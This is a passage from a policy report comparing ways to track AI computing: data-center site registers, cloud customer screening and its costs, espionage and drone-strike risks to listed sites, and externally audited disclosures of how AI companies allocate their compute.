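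Companies may also have to report the same facts several times. DIGITALEUROPE complained that France, Spain and Italy read the EU directive as requiring each operator to publish site-level data on its own website and justify every exemption, even after it has filed with the EU. A campus in California might likewise have to file with its city or county, the state's Energy Commission, the AI regulator and, if the House energy bill became law, the Environmental Protection Agency. If all four used one site number, and the AI regulator could read the other three filings, the campus would only have to tell the AI regulator about its chips, owners and tenants.

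The remaining burden falls on data centers that do no AI work. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding non-AI computing from any such controls, but a regulator can't know which sites do no AI work without asking. Pilz and Heim's upper estimate for 2023 was 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. If each spent eight hours a year on a full filing, the total would be 10,600 hours, twice the Bureau's estimate for the AI companies. A one-hour declaration that a site has few or no accelerators would cut this to 1,325 hours.

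### What screening costs

The Commerce Department expected its cloud proposal to affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The lower number covers the main cloud providers. The higher one also includes all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though the Department thought most of them would not be affected. About 99 percent of those resellers are small businesses.

Each company would spend about $1,800 on reading the rule and $9,440 on designing an identity-checking program, which the Department estimated would take 80 hours of a manager's time. Running the program costs more. With updates and yearly certification, the total could reach $170 million a year, according to Data Breach Today. Spread over 1,837 companies, that is about $92,500 each.

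Screening could cost more than 200 times as much as the cluster proposal in total but less than twice as much per company, so most of the difference comes from the number of companies. In its high estimate, the Department also assumes that every provider would have to change its procedures, while in its low estimate it assumes that a fifth have already designed a program.

The 2024 proposal is broad for reasons that have little to do with AI. Slack, Duffy and colleagues write in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that its definition of a covered service would include proxy servers, domain-name lookups and networks that deliver web content. Hackers use these services, but nobody trains large models on them. A rule limited to companies that rent out accelerators in bulk would cost a small fraction of $170 million.

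The i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, told the Department that the proposal had fatal flaws and would harm the privacy of internet users worldwide and, ultimately, American national security. Its privacy point is fair, because screening would leave identity records with hundreds of companies, some of them small, whereas a register would put a shorter list of corporate facts in one place.

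### Spies, drones and a list of sites

A registry would also put this information in one place, where spies could target it. Sastry and colleagues warn that reports on large-scale computing would be "a uniquely attractive target for commercial and sovereign espionage". An official who left the regulator to join an AI company could also take valuable knowledge with them. Their warning concerns reports of how much computing each developer uses for training, which would reveal a competitor's progress. A list of buildings, chips and tenants is less revealing, but the Bureau still called the information in its cluster proposal "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it.

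Since March 2026 there has been some evidence on whether a list would help someone who wants to destroy a site. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another exploded close enough to a third, in Bahrain, to damage it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites Uptime Institute as calling this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies. Amazon builds each region from several separate data centers so that the region can survive the loss of one, but the Emirates region lost two of its three.

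The struck data centers were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), and some customers had permanently lost data, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026), though this is only Iran's account.

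Iran found Amazon's data centers in the Middle East without any AI site register. At first it was unclear whether Iran had aimed at Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard then said it had chosen the Bahrain site because Amazon runs American military work there. Amazon would not comment, and an Air Force contractor said the more sensitive government work stays in the United States.

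If Iran's explanation is true, it attacked because of who it thought the tenant was, which would make tenants' names the most dangerous part of a register. Addresses would add little, because an AI campus of several square kilometers is visible from orbit, and Epoch AI already lists 99 sites with estimates of their power and chips. DIGITALEUROPE argued in 2024 that figures for energy use and data traffic would show attackers which sites matter most. For large AI sites, the public estimates already do that fairly well. A register would help attackers more with medium-sized sites, where outsiders know less.

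The regulator could publish the names and locations of registered sites, which are mostly public already, and keep the tenants and exact chip counts in a separate system that few officials can access. Outsiders could then notice if a campus was missing from the list, as they could with the EU's planned labels.

### Registering sites and screening large tenants

The two designs are fairly easy to combine. In the simplest version, operators register their sites, and cloud companies verify only customers who rent more than a stated share of a site. This avoids most of the cost of the 2024 proposal, since few customers rent on that scale. Heim and colleagues have in mind customers whose projects cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

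The unfamiliar firm would still escape if the threshold were 10 percent of a site, because it has 4 percent of a site of 500,000. A customer's share of a site is a poor measure of what it can do, since a tenth of a small site may be a harmless amount of computing, while a twentieth of Colossus 2 is about 74,000 H100-equivalents.

A better rule would set a fixed threshold per customer and count everything the customer rents from one provider across all regions. With a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the provider would have to verify the identity of a firm renting 20,000 H100s, whether American or foreign, and report its name to the regulator. The provider already tracks the total for billing.

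A customer could still stay below the limit by dividing its rentals among providers. The same firm could take 6,700 H100s from each of three cloud companies, for example. Splitting a training job this way is slow and awkward, but a firm running many smaller experiments would hardly be affected. Subleasing leaves the same gap in customer screening as in the register, because a reseller could keep each of its customers below the limit even if one person controlled several of them.

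This combination also does nothing to show how owners use their own chips.

### Registering sites and auditing how companies use them

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed that leading AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). Lifland wants to slow the development of more capable AI. He argues that nearly any agreement to do so requires evidence that nobody is doing forbidden work on chips the auditors can't see.

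Advisers to the United Nations think this kind of checking is realistic. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing, its location and its division between training and use among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published a detailed method a week after Lifland's article. It has four steps:

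1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, estimates how many chips were idle, and sorts the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that do not.
3. It publishes the result, for example every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a description of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group.
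4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In one example, a company that has not slowed down uses 64 percent of its computing for research on more capable AI, uses 19 percent to serve customers, and leaves 7 percent idle.

AI companies already have rough figures of this kind. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At most 27 percent of that spending went to serving customers and at least 66 percent to training, research and internal use. Tom's Hardware partly estimated these percentages, and Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. But false statements in a prospectus carry legal liability, and Dean and Larsen want the disclosures moved to a channel with that kind of liability as soon as possible.

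Lifland's proposal applies to a company wherever its chips are and does not include a site register. A register would help auditors with the harder half of their task, finding computing that the company left out. Suppose the register shows that a company has 300,000 H100-equivalents across all registered sites. Over two weeks (336 hours), that is 100.8 million H100-equivalent hours. If the company's log, including idle time, adds up to only 90 million, the company has to explain the other 10.8 million, which equal about 32,000 H100s running for the whole period. The auditor could also ask cloud companies for their billing records, which the AI company did not write.

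Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They claim that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing, a company with one million H100-equivalents could still misreport 60,000, more than the 50,500 that would put a site on the register.

They worry especially about two loopholes. A company could describe work on more capable AI as something else, or it could use computing outside its own accounts, for instance by having a partner run experiments or by paying to use another company's AI model for its research. A register would show the partner's site but would not connect it to the company. The auditors would also miss an unfamiliar firm with 20,000 H100s unless somebody had already decided that it belonged among the leading AI companies.

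| Design | Computing it leaves out | Actors it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Site register alone | Sites below the trigger or abroad | Small tenants and most customers of resellers |
| Customer screening alone | Computing that its user owns | Owners, and tenants who bring their own servers |
| Register, with screening of large customers | Small sites, and what owners do with their chips | Customers who split their rentals among providers or names |
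| Register, with audits of computing use | Small sites, and work done through partners or other companies' models | New entrants and any company outside the audit scheme |

The audits also lack common standards. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found no settled method for deciding which activities to count, and only one public set of guidelines, from an association of the large AI companies. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that, in agreements between rival states, checking overall figures such as the split between training and use would not be enough to stop secret AI projects.

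Proposals also differ on when to use such disclosures. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the government to see more of how AI companies automate their research, but would push companies to shift resources away from risky research only after automation passed a danger threshold. Lifland wants companies to start slowing down as soon as possible. Under either plan, officials would need a reliable list of each company's computing.

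The auditors are a weak point for now. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised at a meeting with the Trump administration in early December to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. This comes from a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The promise is voluntary and concerns the safety of models, so the companies could keep it without having an auditor count their chips. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators who work without uniform rules, have much less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest.

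Those conflicts would be more serious for auditors of computing, because they would see a company's research plans and the company would probably choose and pay them. Advocates of outside oversight can also have a stake in it. *Verifying The Stack* (2026), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, proposes a permanent role for third-party overseers of AI deployments and discloses that the firm helped build such a system for the technology company G42. If the government chose the auditors and gave them the site register, they would at least start with a list of computing that the company had not drawn up for them.
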